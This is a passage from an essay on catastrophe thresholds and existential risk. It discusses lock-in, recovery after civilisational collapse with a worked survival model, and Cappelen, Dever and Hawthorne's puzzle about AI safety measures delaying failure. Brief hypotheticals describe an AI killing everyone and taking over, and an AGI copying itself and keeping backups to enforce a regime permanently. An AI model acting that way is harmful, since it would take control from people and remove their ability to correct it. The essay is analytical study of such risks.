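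They doubt that the stakes would be higher in the case of convergence, since people could discover moral truths and still ignore them. In the case of valorium, they accept that some ways of comparing moral theories imply higher stakes. But those comparisons also imply that a theory on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than others should count for more than one on which it is only 1,000 times better, unless the first theory is at least 100 times less likely. A theory with a ratio of ten billion should count for more still, and the ratios could keep rising without limit. This is a good reason to distrust these comparisons, but it doesn't settle how people should weigh the theories instead.

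### Damage that fades and damage that lasts

Even if surviving futures could vary a great deal, harm just under the line might not matter if its effects always faded. On this view, the effects of dictatorships, world wars and cultural changes would all disappear over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support maximising the chance that a civilisation descended from humanity survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and took over would itself count as such a civilisation, so the rule would give no reason to work on preventing it.

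They also think it at least as likely that this century will see a lock-in as that it will see extinction. A lock-in is a point after which civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave the state it is in, or to avoid the state it is heading for. They describe two ways it could happen:

- An artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and check later versions against the original to make sure that its goals hadn't changed.
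- Groups that settle other star systems could keep them forever, if the distances make it much easier to defend a system than to conquer one. The first division of space would then be permanent.

Both claims are speculative. No institution has lasted even a million years, and nobody knows whether an AI could prevent every error or rebellion for that long. But the argument doesn't need much certainty. Suppose a disaster makes civilisation 5% less valuable for ten years and has a 2% chance of making that loss permanent. The expected long-run loss is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the same as from a 0.1% risk of extinction. This is also the level at which MacAskill and Assadi would prioritise an issue alongside existential risk.

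Whether near-line harm matters in the long run may therefore depend more on what it leads to than on its size. The effects of a blackout that did $98 million in damage would normally fade within a year or two. But if the blackout led a government to take emergency powers just before somebody built an AI that could enforce them, the effects might last far longer than those of a deadlier disaster at another time. A line drawn in dollars or deaths doesn't measure this difference. MacAskill and Assadi give a similar example of a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and within those twenty gets an AI that makes the regime permanent.

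People who accept this argument can still give existential risk great weight. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that work on improving the futures in which humanity survives complements work on preventing catastrophes such as extinction.

### Whether a second attempt would be as easy

Harm just under the line would also matter under maxipok if a disaster that people survived made a later existential catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated damage makes a society more fragile while it is still standing. If civilisation collapsed, people would have to rebuild it and then get through the same dangers again.

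In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom was fairly optimistic about rebuilding after a collapse of civilisation. He called such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", as long as people could recover, and found it hard to think of a plausible one that humanity would survive but that would make rebuilding permanently impossible. However, every collapse in history has been local, with other societies left to carry on, so there is no example of recovery from a global one. Bostrom had been more cautious in *Existential Risks*, which points out that people have already used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore. A society starting again might not be able to recover without them, though it would be easier if much technical knowledge survived.

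Lost resources could do lasting harm even if people were certain to rebuild. Suppose a civilisation with modern weapons has a probability $r$ of destroying itself each year, until it becomes safe after $N$ years, perhaps by settling other planets. Its chance of getting through is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

With $r$ at 0.3% and 100 years to go, the chance of getting through the dangerous period is about 74%. After a collapse, the new civilisation would have to go through the whole period, which might take 150 years with the original resources. If scarce fuel and metal slow its progress, the period lasts longer and the total risk rises.

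| How much slower progress is | Years in danger | Chance of getting through | Cost of the collapse, as a share of the cost of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slower | 150 | 64% | 14% |
| Half the speed | 300 | 41% | 45% |
| A quarter of the speed | 600 | 16% | 78% |

The last column shows how much of the original 74% chance is lost, assuming people get only one more attempt. If progress were a quarter as fast, a collapse that people survived would, by maxipok's own standard, be more than three quarters as bad as extinction.

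The speeds are guesses, and two of the model's other assumptions are also questionable. It assumes that the annual risk is the same in both civilisations, although survivors might be more careful, or might inherit dangerous weapons. It also assumes that a safe period eventually arrives. If it never did, the chance of lasting success would fall to zero with or without a collapse. But the model shows why designers can't treat every survivable disaster as harmless in the long run. An AI that checked only whether humanity would survive a plan would approve one that caused a survivable collapse, even though the collapse lowered the chance of lasting success.

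### The case for failing early

Some disasters might instead make a later one less likely or less severe. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall later could kill her.

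They argue that safety measures for AI may do the same thing as the chalk:

1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people shouldn't add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so even an early one would far exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to decide which premise to reject.

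The easiest premise to doubt is that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would do harm of 10 and a later one harm of 100. If safety measures only delay the failure, they make things worse by 90. If they have more than a 90% chance of preventing it altogether, they are worth having. Cappelen and colleagues think prevention is unlikely, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would occasionally exceed safety. But this shows only that perfect safety is difficult, not that failure is certain.

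A catastrophe line most resembles another reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider, which is to limit the damage a failure does. If the line works, the climber can fall only from a low height. They answer that such limits are also fallible and may delay failure until AI is more powerful. They accept that some measures could still be worthwhile, such as handles on the cliff that make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab. A catastrophe line carries a similar danger, because people may give more power to a system that has a good record under the line, so that the line eventually fails when the system can do much more damage.

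The argument also compares only the first failures, and a smaller first failure doesn't necessarily mean less harm in total. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Letting the village be destroyed makes the first failure smaller, but if the other attacks go ahead regardless, 2,000 more people die. It reduces expected deaths only if the destruction of the village leads to precautions that protect the town or the city. Lowering the chance of the attack on the town by seven percentage points would be just enough, since that saves 2,100 lives on average.

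An early failure therefore has to change what people do next, and Cappelen and colleagues offer no evidence about how often this happens. They also doubt that people would learn fast enough to keep up with AI. Even with a precise warning, most groups in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment aimed too low to be safe. On the other hand, Bostrom observed that people learned to manage ordinary dangers by trial and error. This is impossible with an existential catastrophe because nobody gets another try, so people could only learn from AI failures that they survive.

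A failure helps only if people notice it, understand its cause and can still act on what they learned. A $98 million blackout could meet those conditions, since engineers would investigate it with the rest of the country intact. A collapse just short of extinction probably wouldn't, because it could destroy the laboratories, governments and records needed to prevent the next one.
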